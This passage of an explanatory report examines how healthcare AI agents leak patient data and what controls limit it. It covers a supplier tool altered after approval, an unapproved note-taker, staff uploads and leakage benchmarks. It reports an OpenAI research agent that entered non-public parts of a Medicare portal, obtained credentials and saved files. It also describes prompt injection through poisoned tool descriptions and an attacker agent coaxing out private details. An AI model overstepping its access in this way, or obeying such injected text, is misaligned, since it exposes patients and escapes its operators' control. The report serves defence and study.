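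The agents in the study were general-purpose assistants in a test environment, and the researchers recorded individual failures without measuring how often each would occur. The results show that agents with real email and chat accounts can make these mistakes, but not how likely a hospital's own scheduling agent is to make them.

### A supplier's tool that changes after approval

The clinic in the referral example might rent an MCP server that its fax company runs on its own computers. A careful clinic would review the server's tools and their descriptions before connecting it, but the company can replace the code at any time while keeping the same tool names. Suppose an update makes the fax tool keep a copy of every page for a new analytics product. The intake agent would call the tool as before and receive the same confirmation. Nothing in the model's input would reveal the change, so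 even a model that resisted every prompt injection would keep sending referral letters through the server.

An attacker who broke into the supplier's systems could make the same change, and would receive data from every clinic that used the tool. The attacker could instead rewrite the tool's description, which would be prompt injection through a source the clinic had already approved. Akamai lists poisoned tool descriptions and attacks on the platforms that host MCP servers among the methods researchers have found, but gives no figures for how often either occurs.

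How well a clinic can guard against changes to an approved tool depends on who runs the tool's server. If the clinic runs it, staff can keep the version they approved and examine each update before installing it. If the supplier runs it, the clinic's software can compare the current tool names, inputs and descriptions with the approved ones and stop the agent when something differs. This comparison would catch a rewritten description but not new code behind an unchanged one. To guard against new code, the clinic has to rely on its contract with the supplier and on sending the tool as little data as possible.

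Keeping an approved version can also leave security flaws unfixed. A clinic that had approved the HealthLake server in June 2026 and then refused all changes would still have had the credential flaw after AWS fixed it in July. Someone has to review security fixes within days, which a large hospital can probably manage but a small practice may not be able to.

### The transcription agent in Ontario

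A clinic that thoroughly reviews its connectors and suppliers can still miss agents that employees bring in. Otter.ai, the AI note-taker that joined the Ontario hospital's liver rounds, belonged to a physician who no longer worked there, and the hospital had never approved it.

The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). The physician had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy, so the invitation stayed in his personal calendar after he left. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device, and the program found the invitation in that calendar. It then shared a transcript containing the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven patients.

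The 65 recipients cited in news reports are all the people on the email's recipient list. Of these, 53 told the hospital that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other twelve appeared to have left the hospital. The regulator advised deleting the email from their hospital accounts and following up with anyone who had received it at an outside address, so it is unclear how many of the twelve copies went to outside addresses.

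Otter.ai also had the recording. The hospital told the physician to ask the company to delete it, but he did not reply. According to the letter, the hospital should have sent the company its own request.

Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the program acted as the physician's agent and attended a meeting without him. It had no access to the EHR, and nobody had hijacked it. It joined because the physician still had access that everyone, probably including him, had forgotten. People often leave old access unused for years, but an agent that scans a calendar may use it the same month.

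In response, the hospital set its firewall to block Otter.ai and similar tools on its premises. This would probably not have kept out a program that joined an online meeting from a former employee's account. The regulator also recommended an audit of how the hospital removes access when people leave, and a virtual lobby where the host must admit each participant. Either could have stopped this incident, though the lobby would have worked only if the host had recognised the name as a program's.

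### Patient data uploaded to unapproved tools

The incident at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore involved more patients and a simpler mistake. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reports that a worker used an unapproved AI tool and that the hospital offered credit monitoring. According to a local news site's account, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the worker uploaded a spreadsheet of patients whom the hospital admitted or treated between May and September 2026. It may have included their names, record numbers, treatment dates, departments and medications, but no Social Security numbers or financial account details.

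The hospital found the upload during an internal review. It told the employee to delete the file and the conversation, and asked the tool's operator to delete the data. The published details don't show whether the operator kept a copy. Credit monitoring can't detect the more likely harm from this spreadsheet, which is that someone learns which department treated a patient and what drugs they took.

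Other US providers reported similar uploads the same year:

- Loma Linda University Health (2026) told patients that on 25 May, during an approved research study, someone had inadvertently uploaded a file to an external AI platform. The file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and some orthopaedic details.
- At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, staff entered radiology data into AI tools between 10 and 20 June, against the institution's policy. The data included record numbers and clinical details but no names. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that Weill Cornell found out on 6 September, eleven weeks after the last upload.
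- In Washington State, an employee of a mental health facility repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing names, diagnoses and medication. According to 葉 (2026), in *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*, the state wrote to the families of twelve patients there, and a similar incident at a second state hospital affected four more.

The reports on these cases do not mention an attacker or an agent acting by itself. In each case, a person gave patient data to a tool, apparently to get some work done. The cases show that staff at well-resourced institutions send data to AI tools that the institution has not approved, and that the institution may not notice for months. The employee at Johns Hopkins uploaded one spreadsheet, but an unapproved agent with continuing access to the same employee's mailbox or files could have passed on every later spreadsheet too, without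 anyone deciding to upload it.

The four providers' responses were also similar and rather weak. Each asked either the employee or the platform to delete the data, then had to rely largely on trust that this had been done. Staff in several of these cases seem to have had a real task to finish, so a provider that supplies an approved tool for the same work is more likely to prevent the next upload than one that only forbids uploads.

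### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

The intrusion into an Australian government system in June 2026 differs from the other incidents because the agent itself went beyond what its operator intended. Services Australia, a government agency, runs a public website with statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), OpenAI had asked a research model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the published figures. It then entered parts of the portal that were not open to the public, obtained internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own there.

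OpenAI reviewed the activity and found no evidence that the agent had reached records of individual patients. Its first email to Services Australia, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), reported no evidence of access to credentials, but the company later said the model had obtained credentials, among other things.

The government described the portal as separate from the systems that handle claims, payments and personal information, so it should have held no patient records. This is the best reason to believe that patient records were safe, and it does not depend on OpenAI. However, credentials from one system can sometimes open others. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported in September that there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network, but a forensic investigation was still under way in late October.

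Some outside experts doubted at first that the agent had hacked anything. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026), a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre questioned whether the event was a hack in the normal sense. Documents tabled in parliament in November weaken that objection because they show that the agency's security staff had confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September.

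OpenAI told Services Australia about the access on 10 September, 84 days after the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave for it. For about eight weeks, nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed what the agent had done. The company found it in August while reviewing billions of past agent runs, then took about four more weeks to notify the agency. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), judged both the timing and the method inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory deadlines for such reports. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved.

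This was an internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and it was looking for statistics, not working as a health agent in a hospital. But the same behaviour would matter in a hospital, where an agent that can't find a result through its usual tool might try another route that its permissions happen to allow. This could happen without an attacker and without anyone intending to disclose anything. A rule in the agent's standing instructions might not stop it, so the hospital would need permissions that fail safely when the agent tries something unexpected.

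### Whether an attacker has hijacked a working health agent

None of these incident reports describes an attacker hijacking a health agent to steal patient data. Otter.ai worked as designed, employees uploaded the files at the US providers, and no outsider was steering OpenAI's model. HiddenLayer and Mindgard did manipulate working health products, but they were researchers testing for weaknesses. Researchers still have good technical reasons to expect theft through a hijacked health agent.

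That is less reassuring than it would be for ransomware, which victims notice when their screens lock. A hijacked intake agent's access log looks ordinary. If a hospital discovered the theft, it might attribute it to a stolen credential or a careless employee, particularly if it had not kept the text the agent had read. Few hospitals could examine an agent's past activity as thoroughly as OpenAI did, and even OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion in Australia.

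## How patient data passes from one agent to the next

When a clinic's intake agent passes a cardiology referral to the scheduling agent, its message may contain the whole referral letter or only the patient's name and the test she needs. Staff who see only the finished booking can't tell which. Anyone who later takes over the scheduling agent gets whatever it has received.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. They found this case in healthcare workflows they audited, and they built a benchmark to measure how often this happens.

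### Seven channels and a definition of a leak

AgentLeak distinguishes seven channels through which data can travel.

| Channel | In the referral example |
|---|---|
| Final output | The appointment confirmation that staff or the patient see |
| Hand-off messages | The intake agent's message to the scheduling agent |
| Tool inputs | A search sent to the EHR, or pages sent to the fax service |
| Tool results | The chart that the EHR returns |
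| Shared memory | Case notes that both of the clinic's agents can read |
| Logs | The record of each step, often with the model's reasoning |
| Files | A saved PDF of the approval request |

Each test case lists the sensitive fields in a record and the fields allowed for the task. A leak occurs when a sensitive field that isn't allowed appears in a channel's content. The detector also looks for paraphrases, so the wording need not match the record. The allowed fields can differ by channel, so a field that belongs in a hand-off message may still count as a leak in a log.

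The next table applies this definition to the referral letter.

| Item in the letter | In the message to the scheduling agent | In the request to the insurer's approval agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Allowed | Leak |
| Insurance number | Leak | Allowed |
| Test requested | Allowed | Allowed |
| Symptoms and test results | Leak | Allowed if they justify the test |
| Medications | Leak | Leak |
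| Depression nine years ago | Leak | Leak |
| Remark about trouble at home | Leak | Leak |

Her history would also be a leak in a message to the patient's own assistant, unless she had asked for it.

This definition counts an insurance number sent to the scheduling agent the same as the episode of depression, although the patient would probably care much more about the depression. It also depends on who writes the list of allowed fields. Some patients have to stop taking a heart drug before a stress test, so a clinic might reasonably let the scheduling agent see that one medication. For AgentLeak, two experts in each domain rated how necessary every field was, and a field was allowed only if both considered it at least probably required. The two healthcare experts agreed closely.

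### What the benchmark found

AgentLeak has 1,000 test cases, 250 in healthcare and the rest in finance, law and corporate work. The median case has 29 sensitive fields, and the task needs three of them. The researchers ran the cases between October 2025 and January 2026 on five models that are now old: Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They ran each case once with a single agent and once with two, a coordinator that delegates work and a worker that does it. This produced 4,979 usable traces, each a record of one case run on one model.

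With two agents, data leaked through hand-off messages in 68.8% of traces, shared memory in 46.7% and final outputs in 27.2%. A single agent leaked data through its final output more often, in 43.2% of traces. Dividing the work raised the share of traces with a leak anywhere to 68.9%. The division may not be what reduced leaks in final outputs, since the two-agent version also gave the model more structured instructions.

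The gap was widest in healthcare, where hand-off messages leaked in 87.1% of traces and final outputs in 24.7%. In 777 of the 1,245 healthcare traces (62.4%), an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean, so an audit of final outputs alone would have missed the leak.

Hand-off messages leaked data more often than final outputs on every model, but the rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in the hand-off messages of 28.1% of traces and in 3.3% of final outputs, while the figures for Mistral Large were 96.2% and 47.5%. A clinic's choice of model could therefore greatly affect how often data leaks.

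The researchers also checked tool inputs and logs, using 100 cases per model. Agents sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, and sensitive data appeared in the logs even more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reached a tool in 74% of cases and the logs in 85%. The model sometimes wrote a detail in its reasoning but left it out of the tool call, and the software then saved that reasoning in the logs.

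### Why hand-off messages leak more than answers

One reason agents pass on more patient data than necessary is that a model can't easily predict what the next agent will need. Leaving out a detail may make the task fail, while including an unnecessary one causes no visible problem. Developers also train models largely on conversations with people, so training may make a model more careful about what it shares with a person than with other software.

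El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, tested the idea about training. They gave four models a confidential record, a privacy policy and a request, and changed only the description of the recipient. In the healthcare cases, the models leaked confidential information in 59% of responses when the recipient was described as a person using a secure portal and in 83% when it was described as an AI agent.

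These rates are high because the requests were designed to draw out private data. In a separate test with ordinary requests, the models leaked 12% of the time. The difference between recipients is more informative. GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The gap between the engineer and the agent could be due to chance, so a model may be less careful with any recipient that sounds technical, whether human or AI. A controlled follow-up on Llama 3.3 70B found that the recipient had no reliable effect.

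Requiring the models to reply in JSON, a format made of named fields, lowered the healthcare leakage rate for agents from 83% to 71.5%, which was still far from sufficient. The field names sometimes seemed to prompt the models to fill them in, so a format with a field for diagnoses is likely to produce messages that contain diagnoses.

### How far to trust the numbers

In *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi and colleagues), checks on final outputs alone missed about 60% of the traces with a leak, and about 72% in healthcare. This is higher than the paper's statement that such checks "miss 41.7% of violations", because 41.7% is the share of all traces, including those with no leak, in which the final output was clean but an internal channel leaked. Since 68.9% of all traces leaked somewhere, the share of leaking traces missed is 41.7/68.9, or about 60%.

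The figures on attacks warrant more caution. Half of the cases had no attack, a quarter had a weak attacker who could plant text in a document or web page, and a quarter had a strong attacker who controlled a tool or an agent. Hand-off messages leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attacker and 66.3% with a strong one, so the attacks made almost no difference to the leak rate.

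The paper nevertheless reports an attack success rate of about 80%. It counts an attack as successful if any sensitive field leaked through any channel during the attack, even if the attacker never received the data. Most of those leaks would probably have happened without the attack. To isolate the attacker's effect, researchers would have to compare the same cases with and without the attack and check what reached the attacker.

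The researchers also report lower hand-off leakage, of 28% to 35%, in a smaller set of attack-free tests on four popular agent frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. The attacks in the main experiment don't explain its higher rate of 68.8%, although the researchers say they do, because the attack-free traces in that experiment leaked at 69.3%. The choice of cases is a more likely cause. A clinic can't use either figure to predict its own rate, and would have to measure its agents on its own tasks.

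A trace counts as leaking if it contains even one disallowed field, so the 87.1% rate for healthcare does not show whether agents typically passed on one surplus detail or the whole chart. The paper is also inconsistent about which fields are allowed. Its main definition applies the allowed set channel by channel, but a table of terms describes all sensitive fields as unauthorised on internal channels. Under the table's stricter rule, a hand-off message containing only the patient's name could count as a leak.

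The reported leak rates could be too high or too low. The researchers call them lower bounds because the detector missed 7.4% of leaks in testing, but it also flagged 4.8% of clean passages, and a trace can contain many passages. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks confirmed 94, which suggests that most are real under the benchmark's definition.

### Whether sharing inside one clinic is a leak

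A clinic could object that most of this is not a leak in the ordinary sense, because no outsider learns anything when the scheduling agent receives a paragraph it doesn't need. The clinic owns both agents, and its receptionists may be able to open the chart anyway.

El Yagoubi and colleagues accept much of this. They say their benchmark mainly measures sharing beyond what a policy allows, not breaches. They count such sharing because each extra copy can end up in a log, outlast the task or be taken by whoever compromises the receiving agent. Privacy law can also restrict sharing within an organisation, as the US minimum necessary rule does for many uses of PHI.

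The strength of the objection depends on how the clinic runs its agents. The extra paragraph adds little risk if the scheduling agent deletes each message after booking and few people can read its logs. But if the clinic rents the agent from a company whose engineers can read those logs, the paragraph has already left the clinic.

### What filters catch and what they miss

Most privacy filters check what an agent tells the user. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested several of them on attack-free cases chosen to strain the defences. A filter on the final output cut output leakage from 48% to 1%, but leakage on internal channels stayed at 31% because the filter did not check them. Telling the model to protect privacy cut output leakage to 19%, but internal leakage only to 29%.

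The researchers then built an interceptor, a program that checks hand-off messages and shared-memory writes and masks any field outside the allowed set. In 120 cases, it cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents completed 73.9% of tasks with it and 78.6% without it. Most of the extra failures came in cases where one agent legitimately needed data that the other held. When the researchers blocked all sharing of sensitive data between agents in a separate set of 50 cases, task success fell to between 35% and 65%.

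A loss of about five points might be acceptable in a clinic where staff take over the failed tasks. But the researchers had already labelled every sensitive field in every case and decided which ones the task needed, while a real referral letter arrives as free text with no labels. The 2.4% therefore shows what checking internal channels can achieve when the rules are complete, and writing those rules is likely to be harder than checking the channels.

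A filter must also recognise sensitive information when the wording changes. Pattern matching works well for identifiers with a fixed form, such as a US Social Security number or a diagnosis code, but it would miss a hand-off message saying that the patient "may need extra reassurance, given her low mood some years ago". That message reveals her past depression without naming the diagnosis or giving its code.

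AgentLeak classified 226 leaks, and 82% were of this kind. Detecting them required a language model that compared the message's meaning with the record. Unique marker strings planted in the records caught 8% of the leaks, and searches for standard formats caught another 10%. The 82% is approximate because 226 is far fewer than the thousands of traces that leaked. A separate test on 1,000 labelled passages supports it, though. Marker strings and format searches together found 18% of the leaks, and adding the language model raised this to 93%.

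A language model costs more to run than pattern matching and also makes mistakes. But pattern matching alone will probably miss most of what a clinic's agents rephrase, and they rephrase often because summarising is a large part of their work.

### How the shape of a network affects spread

AgentLeak tested only two agents. With more agents, data can travel further, and a compromised agent can query the others. Athni (2026) warns in *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* that such an agent could word its queries to extract patient data from other clinical systems. This warning is a reasoned scenario rather than a finding about hospitals. It draws on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where people had prompted much of the agents' most striking behaviour.

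In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar scenario. In their experiment, called MAMA, four to six agents discuss a question for up to ten rounds. One agent, the target, has a private document. Another, the attacker, is instructed to ask helpful-sounding questions and collect every type of information. Each agent sees only the messages of the agents connected to it. The researchers used 25 invented documents containing 104 personal details and measured the share of these details that the attacker recovered.

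They compared six network shapes. The table gives the results for six agents, averaged over different positions of the target and attacker.

| Shape | How the agents connect | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Each agent to every other | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star with ring | All to a central agent, and the outer agents in a ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
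| Star | All to a central agent only | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | Each to two neighbours | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | Each to a parent and up to two children | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | In a line | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

With Llama and DeepSeek, the complete network leaked the most and the chain the least. This pattern was much weaker for the two OpenAI models. With GPT-4o-mini, the tree leaked the most, and the differences between network shapes were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The model mattered more than the shape, since GPT-4o leaked less in its worst network than Llama did in its best.

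Much of the effect of the network's shape comes from the distance between the attacker and the target. In a six-agent chain running Llama, with the target at one end, the attacker recovered 21.8% of the details when it was next to the target, 6.4% from three steps away and 1.3% from the far end. Details are lost as each agent in between restates what it has read. In a complete network, the attacker is always one step from the target.

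Central agents are exposed for the same reason. In the star network, an attacker on the outside recovered 30.8% of the details from a target at the centre, but only 12.8% from another outer agent. The clinic's intake agent holds the most patient data and also sits near the centre of the referral network, so it would be the worst agent for an attacker to reach.

Most of the leakage occurred in the first two or three rounds, so a clinic that capped conversations between agents at ten messages would prevent very little of it. Dates, times and places leaked most easily, names rarely, and identifiers such as Social Security and credit card numbers hardly ever. This is only partly reassuring, because the time and place of an appointment can reveal that someone attends an HIV clinic.

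MAMA may understate how much data passes between agents in a real clinic. Its agents discussed general questions, such as the purpose of an identifier on an adoption certificate, which they could answer without the private document. Agents handling a referral have to share some patient data to do their work, and they can pass on other details with it.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied how protected data spreads between agents when there is no attacker. They ran 485 scenarios in networks of different shapes and measured how often the data reached agents added to an original pair. The rate was necessarily 0% with only two agents, since there was no added agent to receive data, and it rose to 52.2% in larger networks. Overall leakage, to any recipient, stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The 52.2% rate shows that connecting an agent is often enough for protected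 data to reach it.

Leakage also depended on the software, differing by a factor of 150 between agent frameworks when the network's shape was held constant. A clinic therefore cannot predict where patient data will go from a diagram of which agents connect to which, and has to record the messages to find out. Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested a filter that removes different information depending on the recipient.

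### How small leaks add up along a chain

A clinic that limits how much each agent may reveal would still want to know how much an outsider could learn from the result of a chain of agents. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In their model, each agent has its own private information, receives a message from the agent before it and writes a message to the next.

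They measure leakage as mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another on average and can be expressed in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, such as whether a patient has a condition that half of patients have. A message that carries 0.1 bits about the answer could let a reader guess correctly about 68% of the time instead of 50%.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that if each agent's message in a chain of N agents reveals at most ε (epsilon) bits about that agent's own private information, the final output reveals at most (2^N − 1) × ε bits about all the agents' private information together. With a limit of 0.1 bits per agent, the maximum is 0.7 bits for three agents and 3.1 bits for five. They conclude that leakage can grow exponentially with the length of the chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

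The bound is valid, but the assumptions behind it support a much lower one. Consider three agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, starting from the last:

1. The final output reveals at most 0.1 bits about the third agent's own private information.
2. Whatever it reveals about the first two agents' information must have come through the second agent's message, and rewriting a message can't add information about its sources.
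3. The second agent's message reveals at most 0.1 bits about that agent's own information, plus whatever came through the first agent's message, which is at most another 0.1.

If each agent in such a chain may leak at most 0.1 bits, three agents leak at most 0.3 bits in total, and five leak at most 0.5. The leaks add up but don't double at each step, which would give totals of 0.7 and 3.1 bits. An early agent's allowance adds no more to the total than a late one's.

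Even the lower total would be hard to rely on in a clinic. The argument holds only if information passes from earlier agents to later ones solely through each message, but a clinic's agents may share memory and open the same chart. The total also covers only what someone could learn from the final output. A person who can read the hand-off messages or logs sees every step, and AgentLeak found most of its leaks there.

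Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also ran experiments with small models in chains of two to five agents. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered medical exam questions, the average leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. They take this as support for their theorem, but the theorem assumes a fixed limit for each agent and concerns what the final output reveals, whereas in the experiment the individual agents leaked more in longer chains. The private information in this test was material such as hidden prompts and routing settings, not patient records.

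When the researchers penalised leakage during training, the average fell to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell by six percentage points in both cases. This is promising for developers who train their own models, but a clinic that rents a model can't retrain it this way.

### When the agents belong to different organisations

The clinic can delete a surplus paragraph from its own agent's memory, but not from the insurer's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, classify connected agents by this difference in control. They distinguish three situations according to the least governance that any two of the agents have in common:

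- One organisation governs all the agents. It can set their permissions, read every message and shut any of them down. The clinic's intake and scheduling agents are in this position.
- Several organisations agree on shared rules, and each governs its own agents. The clinic and the insurer would be here if a contract covered what their agents exchange, how long each side keeps it and who investigates a problem.
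- The agents have no common authority. The clinic probably has no agreement with the company behind the patient's assistant, so its main protection is to check whom it is dealing with and limit what it sends.

One referral can involve all three situations within minutes, and a clinic may be in the third without realising it. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers becomes a connected system as soon as a customer uses an agent to operate it. If a clinic offers patients a chatbot, that chatbot may already be exchanging messages with their AI browsers.

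The report uses "context leakage" to mean an agent revealing to one person data that it handled for another. It gives two main causes. First, developers train most models to talk with one user at a time, so a model does not reliably keep track of who is allowed to know what. Second, free-text messages between agents can contain any information. Reid and colleagues cite research in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several participants, even when explicitly told to protect it.

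They list several remedies, including a separate context for each person and task, and structured hand-offs, in which each message must fit a form with set fields. In the referral example, the scheduling agent's form could have one field for each item in its allowed set and no field for the patient's depression. They also describe a system in which agents handle only placeholders, such as "patient's date of birth", and ordinary software inserts the real value after checking that the recipient is allowed to have it. The insurer would have to accept the same form for its agent, so agreements between organisations matter as much as the clinic's own software.

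Connected agents of this kind were still rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and had yet to see any organisation deliberately link different agents across several business functions. When one agent did pass work to another, it usually did so in a single hand-off rather than a conversation, and the software passed on the entire original context. They note that this leaves little room for misunderstanding. For patient data, however, it is a bad default, because the receiving agent gets every field whether or not it needs it. Their sample did not focus on hospitals, but a clinic that buys a general-purpose agent product may well get the same default.

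Errors travel along the same paths as surplus data. Athni gives the example of an emergency department where one agent misclassifies a fracture on an X-ray, and the agents that assign rooms and staff both act on the mistake. Within one hospital, a radiologist who spots the error can correct the chart and the agents that read it. If the wrong result has also gone to an insurer, the correction must be sent there too, and the insurer's agent may already have refused the treatment.

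## Limiting what patient data each agent can see and send

An insurer's agent can't leak a history of depression that the clinic never sent it. A clinic can restrict patient data when an agent fetches it from the record, when software adds it to the model's input, and when the agent sends a message. The check on fetching is the most reliable because ordinary software enforces it and the wording of a forged letter can't change the result. But the intake agent has to read the whole referral letter, so it will always hold more than the next agent should get, and the clinic needs the later checks too.

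### What an agent may fetch

SMART on FHIR is the standard way for health apps to get permission to use a FHIR interface. An app asks the provider's authorisation server for specific permissions, called scopes, and receives a token that carries them. *SMART App Launch*, published by HL7, the standards body that maintains FHIR, defines each scope by a level, a kind of resource and a set of actions. For example, `patient/Observation.rs` lets an app read and search one patient's observations, such as test results. The other actions are create (c), update (u) and delete (d).

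The level determines whose data the app can reach:

- `patient/` covers one patient, chosen when the app starts.
- `user/` covers every patient whose data the app's user may see.
- `system/` covers whatever data the provider has opened to a program that runs without a user.

A scope can also include a filter, such as one that limits access to laboratory results. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires servers to support some of these finer scopes, but others are still experimental. A badly handled filter can be worse than none. Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data*, a blog post hosted by a company that sells FHIR software, points out that a server returns more data than the agent asked for if it silently drops a filter.

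Scopes can be broader than they look. A wildcard like `patient/*.rs` covers every kind of resource, including any the provider adds later, such as genetic data. An app that only needs to add blood pressure readings has to get permission to create observations of any kind.

Scopes also don't restrict the purpose for which an agent uses data. A token that lets an agent read test results for an insurance request also lets it use those results for anything else. The Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* (2026), a draft specification, comes closer to limiting access to one purpose. A trusted organisation checks the facts of a request, then signs a ticket that identifies the patient, the type of request, the limits on access and usually the requester. Software presents the ticket to a hospital that holds the patient's records and receives a token in exchange. The token allows only what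 the ticket, the software's request and registration, the rules for that type of ticket and the hospital's policy all permit. If a hospital can't enforce one of the ticket's limits, it must reject the ticket.

A referral is one of the draft's example triggers. With such a ticket, the cardiology clinic might fetch only this patient's heart tests from another hospital, and only for a set period. But the ticket does not control what the clinic does with the data afterwards. Each hospital or network also decides whether to accept AI agents. By default, anyone who steals the resulting token can use it until it expires.

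### Acting for a named person

Suppose a receptionist asks the intake agent to summarise a colleague's psychiatric notes. The EHR would block the receptionist from opening them directly. But if the agent logs in only as itself, the EHR checks the agent's permissions, which cover every chart, and returns the notes. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

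Fire Arrow's *MCP for FHIR*, a vendor's white paper, calls this the most common mistake in authenticating agents. The EHR can't apply the receptionist's permissions, and its log lists only the agent. If the colleague later asks who opened the notes, the clinic can't answer from the log.

A delegated token fixes this by carrying both identities:

1. The receptionist logs in and receives a token.
2. The agent's software sends that token and its own credential to the authorisation server.
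3. The server returns a short-lived token for the agent acting on the receptionist's behalf.
4. The EHR applies the receptionist's permissions and logs both names.

Fire Arrow recommends rejecting any request that does not identify the person behind it. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working draft for internet standards, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) likewise want access decisions and logs to include the user. They forbid giving the model any credentials, so that an injected instruction can't make it reveal them.

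Neither document measures how much these steps reduce leaks. A delegated token also gives the agent as much access as the person who delegated it. A cardiologist's token may cover thousands of patients, so the clinic still needs to combine it with a single-patient scope.

When an agent handles a fax that arrives at two in the morning, no user is involved. SMART usually handles this case with a `system/` scope, which HL7 says covers all the data the provider has configured for that service. The clinic could put a small program between the agent and the EHR to hold this broad credential and pass on only requests about the patient in the fax.

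### Permissions for the referral

The clinic might set these permissions for the four agents in the referral example.

| Agent | May fetch or change in the clinic's EHR | What enters the model's input | May send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | File a document (`DocumentReference.c`) and a test request (`ServiceRequest.c`) for the matched patient | The whole letter, and confirmation of the match | A booking form to the scheduling agent and an approval form to the insurer |
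| Scheduling agent | Read and search free slots (`Slot.rs`); create, read, update and search this patient's appointments (`Appointment.crus`) | Name, contact details, test, urgency, access needs | Date, place and how to prepare, to the patient's assistant |
| Insurer's approval agent | Nothing | Membership number, test requested, the symptoms and results that justify it | Its decision, to the clinic and the patient's assistant |
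| Patient's assistant | Read and search her own appointments (`patient/Appointment.rs`), and more if she authorises it | Date, place, how to prepare, the insurer's decision | Her replies to the clinic, and anything else she chooses |

Ordinary software matches the letter to a patient using the name and date of birth in it. The software returns a single match or passes the case to staff, so the model never receives a list of other patients. In SMART, permission to create a record does not include permission to read one, so the intake agent can file the letter without access to the rest of the chart. An attacker who took over the agent would get this letter and any others the agent still held, but not the patient's earlier psychiatric notes.

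### What enters the model's input

Scopes grant access by type of resource, not by individual field. A FHIR Patient resource can contain an address, the patient's phone number and a relative's phone number. With field selection, software copies only the fields on a list into the model's input. Fire Arrow similarly recommends a tool that returns a patient's recent observations over one that can run any search.

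Masking hides all or part of a value. In Health Samurai's demonstration, a program between the agent and the EHR reduces an invented patient's name to initials and her birth date to a year, and hides her record number, while the EHR keeps the full record. A pseudonym replaces a value with a code that stays the same each time, so an agent can tell that two messages concern the same person without knowing who she is. The model could draft an approval request for "patient 4821", and ordinary software could fill in the real details, as with placeholders.

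These methods work well on structured fields because the software knows what each field contains. Free text is much harder. A letter might say that the patient has slept badly since leaving her husband, who teaches at the village school. That sentence contains no name or number, but a neighbour would recognise her. Health Samurai warns that its masking is not legal de-identification, since a rare diagnosis and an unusual sequence of dates can still identify one person.

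Ogundoyin and Ikram measured this difficulty on 3,262 sensitive values in agents' messages, tool calls, logs and other output. Software that relied on patterns and name recognition found 85.0% of values such as names and addresses, and 65.1% of values with a fixed format, such as account numbers. It found only 36.0% of values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses. The values came from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, so the rates for clinical letters could differ.

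Some of these misses are easy to fix. Adding one pattern for local phone numbers raised their detection rate from 19.6% to 99.3%, so a clinic has good reason to test a masking tool on its own formats.

### Controlling what the model does with data it has read

The intake agent's model needs the whole letter, so the clinic might try to control what the model writes afterwards. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by adjusting the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes while processing text.

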